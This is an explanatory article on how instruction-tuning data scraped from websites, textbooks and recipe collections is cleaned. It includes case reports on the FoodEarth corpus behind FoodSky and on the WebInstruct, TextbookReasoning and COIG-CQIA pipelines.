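# Cleaning instruction-tuning data scraped from websites, books and recipe collections

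## Instruction data from websites, books and recipe collections, and what can be wrong with it

A language model starts out as a base model, which has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). If the text so far is "How do I make pancakes?", a base model may continue it with a recipe or with another question, since many web pages list questions one after another. In instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, developers train the base model further on instruction-response pairs, each a request and the answer the model should learn to give, so that it answers requests.

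Writing instruction-response pairs by hand is slow, so developers who want hundreds of thousands of them usually turn to existing text: web pages, forums, scanned textbooks and recipe databases. Nobody wrote that text to train a model, and it contains advertisements, repeated passages, spelling mistakes and false claims. Cleaning means removing or repairing such material before training. It is not obvious how much this matters. As Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch note in *FineInstructions* (2026), a model acquires most of its knowledge in pre-training, the stage that produces the base model, while instruction tuning mainly teaches it to follow requests and adopt a style of response. A few thousand bad recipes are therefore a small addition to what the model has already learned.

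### Why an error in the response counts for more

Training works by lowering a number called the loss. In the standard form for instruction tuning, the loss is

L = −(1/N) × Σ log P(r | instruction, earlier tokens of the response)

The sum runs over every token r in every response, N is the total number of response tokens, and P is the probability the model gives to r. The less probable a token is, the more it adds to the sum. With natural logarithms, a token given a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and a mistake given a probability of 0.01 adds 4.61. The formula doesn't account for truth or spelling, so training makes the mistake more probable, just as it would a correct token.

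The training loss does not include the tokens of the instruction. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reason: the model should learn to write answers, and a loss on the user's question wastes training signal and can lead the model to memorise prompts. The model therefore learns to write the misspellings in its training answers, but only to read those in the questions.

Computing the loss only on responses is a convention, and perhaps not the best one. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) proposes a loss that covers both the instruction and the response. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) trained 525 models with different weights on the two parts. Averaged over five benchmarks, the standard setting was not the best for any of the 15 combinations of model and training set, and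 the best setting beat it by an average of 6.55% in relative terms. They chose the best of 35 settings using the same benchmarks, so some of the gain may be luck. A developer who gives weight to the instructions also has to worry about errors in them when cleaning the data.

### How existing text becomes pairs

Web pages usually contain answers without questions, so developers have to supply the questions. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) describes one method, in which a language model reads a page, writes an instruction that the page would answer, drafts its own reply, and revises the draft against the page. Patel and colleagues started instead with real user queries, which they turned into about 18 million templates with blanks. They matched the templates to pages using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar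 meanings. A model fills in the blanks and picks out the answer, at least 80% of which must be copied from the page. This rule limits what the model can invent, but it also carries over any errors in the copied text.

Forums and comment sections already contain questions and answers, but someone still has to identify which is which. *Risks and NLP Design* (2024) used comments from 105,000 recipes on 192 cooking blogs. It counted a comment as a question if it contained a word or phrase such as "how", "substitute" or "can I", and counted the first reply as the answer. Under this rule, a reply can be labelled an answer even if it doesn't answer the question.

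Books take more work to turn into instruction data. For *MegaScience*, Fan, Wang and Liu (2025) collected 12,800 university textbooks as PDF files and converted them to text by optical character recognition (software that reads the letters in an image of a page). They then cut the text into chunks of 4,096 tokens and used a language model to extract questions with their answers. More than 60% of the mathematics chunks contained such pairs, but the share was far lower in other subjects.

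Recipe pages are the tidiest of these sources because many sites label the title, ingredients and steps in the page's code. A template can turn these fields into a question-and-answer pair ("How do I make X?", followed by the ingredients and steps). Where the labels are missing or unreliable, a language model can sort the text into fields. For *Jais 2* (2026), a family of Arabic-centred language models, developers scraped five recipe sites and used Google's Gemini to reorganise the 64,987 recipes that remained after preliminary filtering, so that each could be used for several kinds of question.

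Developers also reuse existing datasets. *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (2025) used handwritten templates to convert annotated language datasets into pairs, found the results highly repetitive, and capped the number of pairs taken from each dataset. *FoodSky* (Zhou, Min and colleagues, 2024) combined nearly all these kinds of source in FoodEarth, a Chinese food corpus of 811,491 pairs.

### The defects

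Leftover markup and advertising are the most visible problems. Raw web crawls are full of advertisements and navigation bars (Liu, Cao and colleagues, *Datasets for Large Language Models*, 2024), and rule-based cleaning doesn't remove all the low-quality text. In *FinerWeb-10BT*, Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025) had a language model label 328,472 lines from a web corpus that had already been cleaned this way, and about 14% of the lines still counted as low quality. Promotion and spam made up 2.2% of all lines, navigation elements 1.0%, and formatting debris and errors 4.0%.

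Off-topic text is harder to spot because it is often mixed in with the content itself. User-written recipes in *Multi-modal Cooking Workflow Construction for Food Recipes* (2020) include remarks like "Look, we are done, excited?" among the steps. The quality of the text depends largely on who wrote it. The roughly 25,000 recipes in *A Highly Clean Recipe Dataset with Ingredient States Annotation* (2025) contain few errors of any kind because they come from a Japanese broadcaster whose editors follow strict guidelines.

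Duplicates may be exact copies or near-duplicates, which differ slightly in wording. Each copy adds tokens to the loss, so a mistake that ten sites have copied weighs ten times as much as a mistake on one. The amount of duplication varies greatly between collections. *Recipe1M+* (2018) found about 2% duplicates and near matches in its set of over a million recipes from more than two dozen sites. In *RecipeNLG*, Bień, Gilski and colleagues (2020) merged that set with recipes they had scraped themselves and had to remove 523,040 records, leaving 2.2 million.

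Surface noise means errors of form, such as misspellings, stray page code and characters that scanning software misread. Factual noise means false statements. A surface error can also cause a factual one, as when a lost slash changes a quantity. Bień and colleagues found that recipes in the older set listed "12 cup" of salad dressing where the web page had "1/2 cup". They checked 100 recipes by hand, and 79 had lost at least one fraction in this way or a similar one. Cleaning may have caused these errors, because the pipeline for *Recipe1M+* removed all non-ASCII characters, including the special slash that many sites use in fractions.

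Instruction data can also be correct but incomplete. Fan and colleagues found textbook answers that skipped the reasoning, and questions that referred to material the reader could not see. *ReciFine* (Ibrahim, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that 92% of *RecipeNLG* recipes list at least one ingredient that the directions never name. That figure probably overstates the problem, because a direction like "combine all ingredients" is clear without naming any of them.

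Training data can also contain questions from the tests used to evaluate the model. Such examples can be good in themselves, but they make the test scores less reliable because a model trained on them may score well by recall. Decontamination is the removal of training examples that also appear in those tests, exactly or reworded. Fan and colleagues looked up the five most similar test questions for each of their own questions and asked a language model whether any was a paraphrase. This removed 76,927 pairs, more than a tenth of what they had left at that point.

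### Filtering, refinement and data selection

Filtering removes examples that break a rule, score below a threshold or fail a reviewer's check. Refinement rewrites an example to repair it. Data selection picks a fixed-size subset of a larger pool, usually by a quality score, which is a numerical estimate of how useful an example will be for training. Many papers use "filtering" and "selection" interchangeably, but selecting the best 10% discards 90% of any dataset, even a perfect one from which an advertisement filter would remove nothing.

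The textbook project used the first two in sequence. It extracted 945,683 pairs, and removing duplicates left 767,893. A language model then rewrote these to add missing context and reasoning, without changing their number. Filtering out pairs that were still defective left 728,767, and decontamination reduced the total to 651,840.

Some filters have little to do with defects. *A Recipe for Creating Multimodal Aligned Datasets for Sequential Tasks* (2020) started with 3.2 million recipes and kept 48,852. It dropped, among other recipes, all those with titles longer than five words and all those for dishes with fewer than three recipes. These rules suited its purpose of comparing versions of the same dish, but they could also remove flawless recipes.

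Refinement avoids that waste by keeping every example. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) deals with a later training stage, where models learn from preferred and rejected answers. It rewrites an instruction if either of two trial responses scores too low, and repeats this until both pass or the attempts run out. The risk is that the rewriting model can introduce errors of its own.

*Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* (2026) divides selection methods into quality-based methods, which assess the example itself, and influence-based methods, which estimate how much training on the example would help with a particular task.

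### A pancake recipe

An invented example shows how these steps interact. A scraper collects a pancake recipe that calls for 200 g of "flower", 2 eggs, 300 ml of milk and 12 teaspoons of salt. The page listed 1/2 teaspoon of salt, but the scraper dropped the slash. An offer of 20% off frying pans appears between the ingredients and the directions. A second site has a copy of the recipe with a new title and "stir" in place of "whisk". The copy also has "flower", but it has no advertisement and the scraper kept the slash in "1/2".

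| Cleaning step | Advertisement | "Flower" | 12 teaspoons of salt | Copy on second site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that deletes lines with sales phrases | catches | misses | misses | misses |
| Dictionary spelling check | misses | misses | misses | misses |
| Check that the page is about food | misses | misses | misses | misses |
| Exact duplicate removal | misses | misses | misses | misses |
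| Near-duplicate removal | misses | misses | misses | catches |
| Rewriting by a language model | catches | catches | uncertain | misses |
| Decontamination | misses | misses | misses | misses |

The spelling check would have caught "fluor", but it misses "flower" because that is a word. The food check passes the page because it is about food. The recipe also passes a check of form. The *Jais 2* prompt marks an entry invalid if it is not a real recipe, if it lacks both ingredients and steps, or if the ingredient field consists mostly of instructions, and none of these applies here.

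Near-duplicate removal catches the copy but may delete the better version. If the rule keeps the longer text, it keeps the page with the advertisement and enough salt to ruin the dish, and deletes the one with the right amount. Running the advertising filter first would help a little. But the disagreement between the two copies was also the best available evidence of an error, and deleting one copy removes that evidence. Bień and colleagues found the missing fractions by comparing two versions of the same recipes before they merged the sets.

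The rewriting model processes one page at a time. It would probably drop the offer and restore "flour". It might also detect that twelve teaspoons of salt is wrong, but its replacement would be a guess, and 1 teaspoon would look as authoritative as the original. If the wrong amount had been 2 teaspoons, the model might well have missed it. Decontamination finds nothing here unless a test question happens to be about these pancakes. Selection by quality score doesn't correct errors, and a fluent, well-organised recipe could score highly with the wrong amount of salt.

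### Precision, recall and F1

To judge a cleaning tool, researchers compare its decisions with labels they trust, usually from people. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 recipes are defective. A filter flags 60, and 40 of those really are defective. Precision is the share of flagged recipes that deserved it: 40/60, or 67%. Recall is the share of defective recipes that the filter found: 40/50, or 80%. F1 combines the two:

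F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 here is 73%. F1 is low whenever precision or recall is low, so a filter cannot score well by flagging everything or by flagging only one sure case.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, makes the same filter look better than it is. It was wrong about 20 good recipes and 10 bad ones, so it is 97% accurate, but a filter that flags nothing would be 95% accurate. F1 can also mislead if the researcher treats the common class as the target. When clean recipes are the target, the filter that flags nothing has a precision of 95%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 97%. A reported F1 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which classes it covers. The classifier that Henriksson and colleagues chose had an F1 of 0.90 for clean lines, and 0.66 averaged over all nine categories with equal weight.

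A filter with low precision removes good examples, and one with low recall leaves bad ones in. Which error is worse depends on how much data there is, which F1 also doesn't take into account. Someone with millions of recipes can lose some good ones without much harm, while someone with a few thousand in a rare language may prefer to keep a few advertisements.

### Four kinds of evidence about cleaning

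Most public information about cleaning comes from construction reports, in which developers describe how they built a dataset. These reports can show which defects turned up and how many examples each step removed, but not whether cleaning improved the model, because nobody trained a model on the uncleaned data for comparison.

A tool test compares the output of one cleaning step with trusted labels, typically using precision and recall. It can show how well a duplicate finder finds duplicates, but not whether duplicates affect the trained model.

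Researchers can go further by training the same base model on two versions of the data and testing both results. Henriksson and colleagues did this with small models trained from scratch on ordinary web text, and those trained on the filtered version reached their target on a common-sense test with up to 25% less data. Such comparisons need care because cleaning can also change other properties of the data, such as its size. Bień and colleagues trained one recipe generator on their own set and one on *Recipe1M+*, and a grammar checker found 2.78 errors per recipe from the first and 7.35 from the second. Recipes written by people averaged 3.64 errors, more than the first generator's, which suggests that grammar checkers are an imperfect measure of quality. Their set was also about twice as large as *Recipe1M+*, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the restored fractions. When a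 method selects a subset, the model trained on it should be compared with a random baseline, a model trained on a random subset of the same size.

In a noise-injection experiment, researchers damage a known share of data they consider clean. Since nothing else changes, this is the best way to isolate the effect of one defect. The damage is not fully realistic, because a program that swaps letters at random does not make the same mistakes as a scanner or a cook writing in a hurry. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) reports results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a test of school mathematics problems. The model answered 80.6% correctly after training with undamaged instructions and 80.0% after training with every instruction damaged. Only the instructions were damaged, so the result does not show what similar errors in the responses would do.

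## Case report: how the FoodEarth food corpus was cleaned

FoodSky is a Chinese language model for cooking and nutrition, released in 2024 in two sizes, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (7B and 13B). Zhou and colleagues trained both on FoodEarth and tested them on multiple-choice questions from China's chef and dietetic examinations. Unlike most reports on how a dataset was built, theirs includes training results. Exam scores fell when they added unchecked data and were better with the final, cleaned set. They conclude that quality may matter even more than quantity.

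### Where the pairs came from

The developers began by sorting possible sources by authority. This can reduce factual errors without anyone having to check individual statements. But a reputable source can still be wrong or out of date, and turning its text into questions and answers can add new errors.

| Source | Pairs | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge graph | 538,376 | 66.2% |
| Public instruction datasets | 253,986 | 31.2% |
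| Books, papers and articles | 20,825 | 2.6% |
| Sum of the rows | 813,187 | 100% |
| Stated size of FoodEarth | 811,491 | |

The rows add up to 1,696 more than the stated total, possibly because the developers made a last round of deletions after counting their sources. The difference is too small to matter for training.

About two-thirds of FoodEarth was generated from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between entries, for example from a dish to each of its ingredients. Text generated from these links contains no advertisements or navigation menus, so it should have needed little of the cleaning that a scraped page needs. However, one wrong link can produce a wrong answer in every pair built on it, and those answers will look as clean as correct ones.

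Almost a third of the corpus came from public instruction datasets, which other people had built for their own purposes and by their own standards. Sorting by authority makes the most sense for books, papers and articles, but these supplied less than 3% of the pairs.

### Checks by people and by GPT-3.5

Ten people spent nearly a month removing noise by hand. If each worked 20 eight-hour days, they had 1,600 hours in total, or about seven seconds for each pair in the final corpus. That is enough time to spot a leftover advertisement, but not to check whether a stew needs 30 minutes or three hours. They may have concentrated on the messier sources. The same hours spent only on the pairs from books, papers and articles would allow more than four minutes each.

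The developers also used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, as a filter. They prompted it to return 1 if a text was related to food and 0 if it was not. A program can easily act on a one-digit answer, and a filter like this can remove a phone review or a car advertisement from a large corpus at little cost. It does not check facts or spelling, so it would keep the pancake recipe with twelve teaspoons of salt.

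A more demanding prompt might not have helped much. GPT-3.5 correctly answered only 54.8% of the exam questions that Zhou and colleagues used to test FoodSky, so it would probably have been a poor judge of whether a statement about cooking or nutrition is true.

Three experts also reviewed the data. This step was the most likely to catch false statements that sound plausible, but the experts are unlikely to have read the whole corpus closely. At ten seconds a pair, reading all 811,491 pairs would take about 2,250 hours, or 94 eight-hour days for each expert. How much their review improved the data depends on what share of it they read and how often they rejected something.

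The developers also generated questions for source texts, and annotators checked the questions. This helps catch questions that are garbled or that the text doesn't answer. It does less to catch errors in the answers, which do more harm, because a question can fit its passage even when the passage is wrong.

### Screening for duplicates

To find near-duplicates, Zhou and colleagues compared texts by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. They first tested eight embedding models on 506 pairs of texts, and the best model got 503 right (99.41%). They then counted two texts as duplicates if their similarity was above 0.9.

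The threshold worked poorly on texts that look alike but have different intents. Questions about food often share most of their words. For "How long should I boil eggs?" and "How long can I keep boiled eggs?" (an invented example), one answer is in minutes and the other in days. If their similarity exceeds 0.9, the filter deletes a useful pair. The developers therefore replaced the threshold with clustering by intent, which groups texts by what the user wants to know.

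The method needed replacing despite its 99.41% accuracy, partly because that figure came from only 506 pairs. Three errors in 506 are compatible with a true error rate anywhere between about 0.1% and 1.7%.

Another reason is the number of comparisons. A corpus of n texts contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which for 811,491 texts is about 329 billion. Nearly all of these are pairs of different texts. If a method wrongly matched one in a million of them, it would produce about 329,000 false matches, and a test with 506 pairs has almost no chance of revealing an error that rare. The test pairs may also have been easier than those in the corpus, with few cases like the two egg questions. The 99.41% is a result for an embedding model, so it is not evidence of how well the clustering worked.

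### The fall at 780,000 pairs

The exam test has 739 questions, 628 for chefs and 111 for dietitians. One question is how to cool a boiled chicken so that the skin stays tender (in cold boiled water), and another is which of four foods is rich in vitamin A (chicken liver). The published examples have four options each, so random guessing would score about 25%.

Zhou and colleagues trained the 7B model on datasets of 200,000 pairs or more, and the 13B model on datasets of 600,000 or more. The data added between 680,000 and 800,000 pairs came from what they call public teaching datasets, whose quality they had not double-checked. The accuracy of both models fell at 780,000 pairs. They then removed low-quality and duplicate data and arrived at the final set of about 811,000 pairs.

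| Model | Training pairs | Exam accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 200,000 | 28.8% |
| 7B, without its two added components | 680,000 | 53.5% |
| 7B, with both components | 680,000 | 60.5% |
| 7B | about 780,000 | fell (no figure in the text) |
| 7B | 811,000 | 61.7% |
| 13B | 600,000 | 49.1% |
| 13B | about 780,000 | fell (no figure in the text) |
| 13B | 811,000 | 67.1% |

It is unclear which runs the 780,000 figure refers to. The charts have labelled points at 760,000 for both models and at 800,000 for the 13B model, but none at 780,000.

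### What else changed between the runs

The final dataset has about 31,000 more pairs than the 780,000-pair set, so the developers must have added new pairs as well as removing bad ones. The number they added is about 31,000 plus the number they removed. The final models may have done better because the bad pairs were gone, because the new pairs were useful, or for both reasons.

The fall in accuracy is somewhat better evidence than the recovery. Zhou and colleagues describe the 680,000-pair set as a high-quality version of the corpus, and they added about 100,000 unchecked pairs to it. If the added pairs had been harmless, accuracy should have stayed about the same or risen. The fact that both models got worse adds some support, but they shared the same training data and exam, so the two results are not fully independent.

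But besides being unchecked, the added pairs came from other sources and may have covered different subjects or used a different style of answer. They may also have duplicated existing pairs, which would have given some topics more weight. Any of these could lower an exam score even if every added answer was correct.

The results for smaller amounts of data are also strange. After training on 200,000 pairs, the 7B model scored 28.8%, barely better than guessing. The ten general-purpose models compared with it, none of them trained on FoodEarth, all scored at least 36.5%. The 13B model trained on 600,000 pairs scored 49.1%, below the 52.7% of a general Chinese model of the same size. A lack of food data doesn't explain why a model trained on hundreds of thousands of food examples does worse than models trained without them. Perhaps the early models gave answers in a form that the scoring did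 not recognise, or the training settings were still poor. If the developers fixed such problems along the way, part of the later improvement is due to those fixes.

FoodSky's accuracy also depends on two components added to the model. One, a topic-based selective state space model, is meant to help it pick up what a text is about. The other retrieves relevant text from outside knowledge bases when the model answers a question. With the data fixed at 680,000 pairs, adding both raised the 7B model's accuracy by 7 points. Switching to the final 811,000 pairs then raised it by another 1.2 points.

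### How much of this could be chance

A score on 739 questions is an estimate of how the model would do on all questions of that kind. The usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the accuracy and n the number of questions. For the 13B model, p is 0.671 and n is 739, which gives 3.4 points either way. For the 7B model it is 3.5 points, and on the 111 dietetic questions alone it is nearly 9.

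The margin of error is larger for a difference between two scores. It would be about 5 points if the two models' errors were unrelated. Here it should be smaller, because both models answer the same questions and will tend to fail on the same hard ones, but calculating it would require the individual answers. The 13B model gained 18 points between 600,000 and 811,000 pairs, which is far too many to be sampling error. The 7B model gained 1.2 points, or nine questions, which could easily be luck. Whether the fall at 780,000 pairs means anything depends on its size, which Zhou and colleagues show only in a chart.

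This margin accounts only for the choice of questions. Two training runs on identical data also produce somewhat different models, because the order of the examples and some of the starting values are random. Researchers usually repeat each run with several random seeds (the numbers that fix these random choices) and report the spread. Zhou and colleagues report neither repeated runs nor confidence intervals, so readers can't tell how much a 7B model's score varies between runs on the same data.

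The reported numbers also contain errors. The 7B model's total is 61.7% in the results table but 60.2% in the text beside it. The table is probably right, since 61.7% is the average of the two exam scores weighted by number of questions. If 60.2% were correct, the model trained on the final corpus would score slightly below the one trained on 680,000 pairs. The table's total for Vicuna-7B, 36.5%, is too low, because the model scored 42.5% on one exam and 36.7% on the other, and an average cannot be lower than both. Mistakes of this size cast doubt on a gain of one or two points, though not on an 18-point gain.

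### Whether the exam leaked into the training data

The developers collected the exam questions from a website. Practice questions for professional exams often appear in preparation books and on teaching sites, and FoodEarth draws on both books and public teaching datasets. Some exam questions could therefore have entered the corpus, word for word or paraphrased. Nine leaked questions that the 7B model would otherwise have got wrong would account for its last 1.2 points.

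The cleaning steps that Zhou and colleagues describe do not include decontamination. They screened the corpus for pairs that repeat each other. Comparing the corpus with the 739 exam questions as well would have added about 600 million comparisons to the 329 billion needed for pairs within the corpus. The knowledge bases that FoodSky's retrieval component searches might also contain exam questions, which would be a second source of contamination.

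The same work includes two more tests, one with 22 questions that need long answers and one with 25 short-answer and essay questions. They show that FoodSky can write answers and not only choose them, but they don't provide an independent check on leakage because their questions come from the same two examinations.

None of this means that the exam scores are inflated. Training on food texts is an obvious possible reason that FoodSky-13B beat GPT-3.5 by 12 points. Leakage is a bigger problem for the claim about cleaning, because the developers changed the corpus between runs, which may also have changed the number of leaked questions.

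### Higher scores from the same corpus

In 2025 the journal *Patterns* published a later version of the study with much higher accuracy. *Researchers Unveil Novel Food-oriented Large Language Model Tackling Data Challenges* (Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2025) gives FoodSky's accuracy as 83.3% on the chef exam and 91.2% on the dietetic exam, up from 67.2% and 66.4% for the 13B model in 2024. The corpus still had 811,491 entries. *The Food Computing Team from IIP Develops FoodSky* (Institute of Computing Technology, 2025), published by the developers' own institute, reports the same scores, and neither announcement explains the improvement.

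Zhou and colleagues' January 2025 data release includes a file named "foodsky-14b". The 2024 models had 7 and 13 billion parameters, so the higher scores may come from a newer and slightly larger base model. If the corpus stayed the same, something other than its cleaning added 16 points on one exam and 25 on the other, far more than the 7B model gained between the 680,000-pair set and the final set.

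### Food models since FoodSky

Developers have built many more food models since 2024, but none of them appears to have repeated the comparison at 780,000 pairs. One reason may be that several of them use sources that need less cleaning. *NutriMLLM* (2026), a family of models that estimate the nutrients in a meal from a photo or short description, takes its training answers directly from NHANES, a large American health survey in which people report what they have eaten. Each answer includes all 65 nutrient values, and no language model writes or rewrites any of them. *Digital twin–supported behavioral intention in mothers of young children* describes a nutrition adviser tuned on Japan's official food composition tables, which list 2,481 foods. For the cooking part of *SearchInstruct* (2025), experts wrote starting questions, favoring kitchen problems such as a stew that is too sour.

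Scraped recipes are still used, sometimes with very light cleaning. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Recipe Generation* (2025) started with more than 180,000 recipes from Food.com, extracted their names, ingredients and instructions, standardised the measurements, and formatted the result as training pairs. These steps make the recipes uniform but do not check them for errors.

*Food-R1* (2026) has a filter that comes closer to checking facts than FoodEarth's 1-or-0 question about relevance. The model learns from food photos labelled with ingredients, portions and calories. The filtering prompt checks whether each ingredient is visible in the photo and whether the quantities and calories are plausible for what it shows. Ingredients that nobody could see, such as salt in a soup, count as uncertain instead of wrong. This filter could catch a portion that is ten times too large, but it needs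 a photo and can check only what the photo shows.

Some later work also tests more carefully. In *FoodSEM*, Gjorgjevikj, Martinc and colleagues (2025) trained a model to link the foods mentioned in a text to entries in three standard food vocabularies. Much of the training data came from 1,000 recipes in which software had linked the foods to two of the vocabularies and experts had corrected the links by hand. The team made sure that no recipe appeared twice, so that a test recipe could not also be a training recipe. They compared the trained model with the untuned model and with prompted general models, which shows that the training helped. They could have learned more about cleaning by training a second model on the uncorrected links.

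The same group followed this with FoodyLLM, a model trained on 225,000 question-answer pairs. Gjorgjevikj, Martinc and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models in food and nutrition science*, tested it on five different splits of the data, so their results depend less on one lucky set of questions than FoodSky's do. Its accuracy at estimating nutrients was between 0.91 and 0.97, against 0.43 to 0.63 for general models. Its F1 for linking foods to vocabularies was 0.93 to 0.98 on artificially generated examples but only 0.67 to 0.84 on real texts, so testing on tidy data can clearly overstate how well a model performs. The comparison is again between a model with food training and models without it, so it shows little about how clean the food data has to be.

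The most careful experiment is small. *FlavourBench* (Chen and Hayretci, 2026) uses cooking tasks in which a model chooses three of eight ingredients, for example to replace a missing one. A program called Epicure scores all 56 possible choices from 0 to 100 in advance. Chen and Hayretci trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters on 270 of the program's best answers, and a control model on answers matched for format and labels. They wrote down their plan beforehand, repeated the training with three random seeds, and tested on 84 tasks built around ingredients that the training tasks had not used. The model trained on the best answers scored 13.3 points higher than the control (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 20.3). The control did no better than the untrained model, so the gain came from the content of the answers, not from learning their format.

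Chen and Hayretci's experiment doesn't test cleaning, because they generated their data instead of scraping it, and the best answer in their tasks is just the one that Epicure scores highest, not necessarily the one that tastes best. But someone could apply the same design to FoodEarth, because Zhou and colleagues released several versions of it in February 2025, including the full 811,000 pairs, the 680,000-pair subset, and an older version whose file name gives its size as 760,000. The older version may be close to the set on which accuracy fell. A rerun would need to use the same base model for every version, run several seeds for each, and search all the versions for the exam questions. It should also include a cleaned copy of the older version with nothing new added, a comparison missing from the original study.

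## Case reports: cleaning data from quiz sites, forums, textbooks and recipe pages

Three projects have published fairly complete counts of what enters and leaves each cleaning step, which show where a pipeline loses most of its material. *MAmmoTH2* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes WebInstruct, 10 million instruction-response pairs in mathematics, science and other subjects, built from quiz sites and forums. Fan and colleagues built TextbookReasoning from university textbooks. *COIG-CQIA* (Liang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) presents 45,173 Chinese pairs collected from 18 sources. Its counts are most detailed for Zhihu, a large question-and-answer site.

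| Dataset | Step | In | Out | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebInstruct | Extraction of pairs | 18 million pages | about 5 million pairs | |
| WebInstruct | Refinement by two models | about 5 million | 10 million | |
| TextbookReasoning | Extraction of pairs | 546,134 chunks of text | 945,683 pairs | |
| TextbookReasoning | Duplicate removal | 945,683 | 767,893 | 81% |
| TextbookReasoning | Refinement | 767,893 | 767,893 | 100% |
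| TextbookReasoning | Filtering | 767,893 | 728,767 | 95% |
| TextbookReasoning | Decontamination | 728,767 | 651,840 | 89% |
| COIG-CQIA (Zhihu) | More than 50 upvotes | 10 million answers | 2 million | 20% |
| COIG-CQIA (Zhihu) | Keyword rules | 2 million | 100,000 | 5% |
| COIG-CQIA (Zhihu) | GPT-4 score above 8 out of 10 | 100,000 | about 8,000 | 8% |
| COIG-CQIA (Zhihu) | Human review | about 8,000 | 5,600 | 70% |

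The textbook project kept 69% of its extracted pairs, while the Zhihu pipeline kept about one answer in 1,800. For the textbook project, Fan and colleagues wanted a large set and repaired most defective pairs instead of deleting them. For Zhihu, Liang and colleagues wanted a small set that people could check by hand. Because the goals differed, the gap between these rates doesn't show that Zhihu is that much worse than a textbook.

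### Finding quiz pages in a web crawl

Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, is far too large to process with a large language model at a reasonable price, so Yue and colleagues started with fastText, a small classifier that represents a text by averaging vectors for its words and short word sequences. They trained it on 100,000 exam problems from educational sites and 100,000 random pages from the archive, then used it to select pages totaling 100 billion tokens. They grouped these pages by website, dropped the smaller sites, and had GPT-3.5 pick out those that might contain questions and answers, which left about 50,000 of the remaining 600,000 or so.

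They then discarded the first batch of pages and trained a better classifier, using pages from the chosen sites as positive examples and pages from rejected sites and the general archive as negative ones. This classifier returned 40 billion tokens. They used GPT-4 to review the list of sites again, which left 18 million pages. Judging sites instead of pages takes little effort, but it discards good threads on otherwise useless sites.

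Next, rules removed advertisements and page code, and Qwen-72B, an open language model, searched the remaining text for question-answer pairs, with the option to return nothing. Even after two rounds of selection, only 30% of the pages contained any pairs.

Many of the 5 million pairs still contained unrelated text, and many answers had no explanation. Yue and colleagues had two models, Qwen-72B and Mixtral-8×22B, rewrite the pairs and fill in missing reasoning. They used two models for variety, which probably explains why the number of pairs doubled. WebInstruct seems to contain about 5 million questions, each in two versions. After the same number of training steps, a model trained on both versions averaged 52.7% over five tests, compared with 51.8% for one trained only on Qwen's versions and 50.6% for one trained only on Mixtral's. The advantage is slight, and the model trained on both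 versions led on only three of the five tests.

### How often refinement adds something false

Yue and colleagues had people compare 50 refined pairs with the originals. Refinement improved 39 of them (78%) and introduced false content into 5 (10%).

Because the sample has only 50 pairs, the estimates are wide: between 65% and 87% for the true share of improved pairs, and between 4% and 21% for the share with new false content. These are Wilson intervals, which suit small counts better than the usual margin of error. In a set of 10 million pairs, the second range would mean 400,000 to 2.1 million pairs with errors that were not on the original page. The estimates are also specific to these two models and to questions of this kind. A model can check the steps it adds to an algebra solution against the given answer, but it has no such check when it fills in a missing oven temperature.

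The new errors evidently did not cancel out the benefits. Yue and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 1 to 10 million extracted or refined pairs, and they report the best results for refined pairs with the standard loss on responses. In their conclusion they credit the data and the loss together, so it is hard to say how much refinement contributed. The three tests cover mathematics, theorems and school science, where a worked solution helps a model a great deal and an invented detail may do little harm.

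### Forums and education sites

Yue and colleagues also trained the model separately on pairs from forums and pairs from education sites.

| Training data | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH (competition maths) | MMLU-STEM (science and maths) | TheoremQA (applying theorems) | ARC-C (school science) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 47.4 | 15.7 | 51.4 | 17.3 | 77.6 | 41.9 |
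| Forums | 51.0 | 24.0 | 54.7 | 21.0 | 78.2 | 45.8 |
| Education sites | 58.0 | 24.8 | 54.3 | 23.2 | 79.5 | 48.0 |

They conclude that data from education sites is consistently better, but forum data scored slightly higher on MMLU-STEM. Almost two-thirds of the difference in average scores comes from GSM8K. The two kinds of site also differ in subject and difficulty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of errors and chatter on forums. Training on forum data still improved on the base model in all five tests.

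The base model scores 47.4% on GSM8K in this comparison but 36.2% in the main results, where Yue and colleagues used published scores if they could find them. This gap is bigger than any gap between forums and education sites. It also affects the headline result, since WebInstruct's GSM8K score of 68.4% is a gain of 32 points over the published score but 21 over the one in this comparison.

### Textbooks

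Fan and colleagues ran two extraction prompts on every chunk of text. The strict prompt extracted a question only if it needed several steps of reasoning and the book gave the full solution. The lax prompt extracted any complete question with an answer. The strict prompt produced 25,483 question-answer pairs and the lax prompt produced 920,200, or 97% of the total. They could accept the lower standard because they planned to repair the answers afterwards.

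Mathematics books supplied 10% of the chunks but 59% of the pairs. A mathematics chunk that contained any questions yielded about 16 pairs, compared with 4 in computer science, probably because mathematics books print long lists of exercises. Deduplication with MinHash, a fast way of estimating how many words two texts share, removed 45% of the chemistry pairs and 16% of the mathematics pairs.

DeepSeek-V3 rewrote each pair using its source passage as a reference. Llama 3.3 70B then identified answers that still lacked reasoning, and DeepSeek-V3 expanded them. Finally, the Llama model removed pairs that contradicted themselves, had no valid answer or still referred to something outside the text.

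Fan and colleagues tested these steps by leaving them out one at a time and training Qwen2.5-7B on the result:

| Training data | Average over the tests |
|---|---|
| Complete pipeline | 58.33% |
| Without the extra reasoning step | 57.33% |
| Without refinement | 13.15% |
| Without decontamination | 58.57% |

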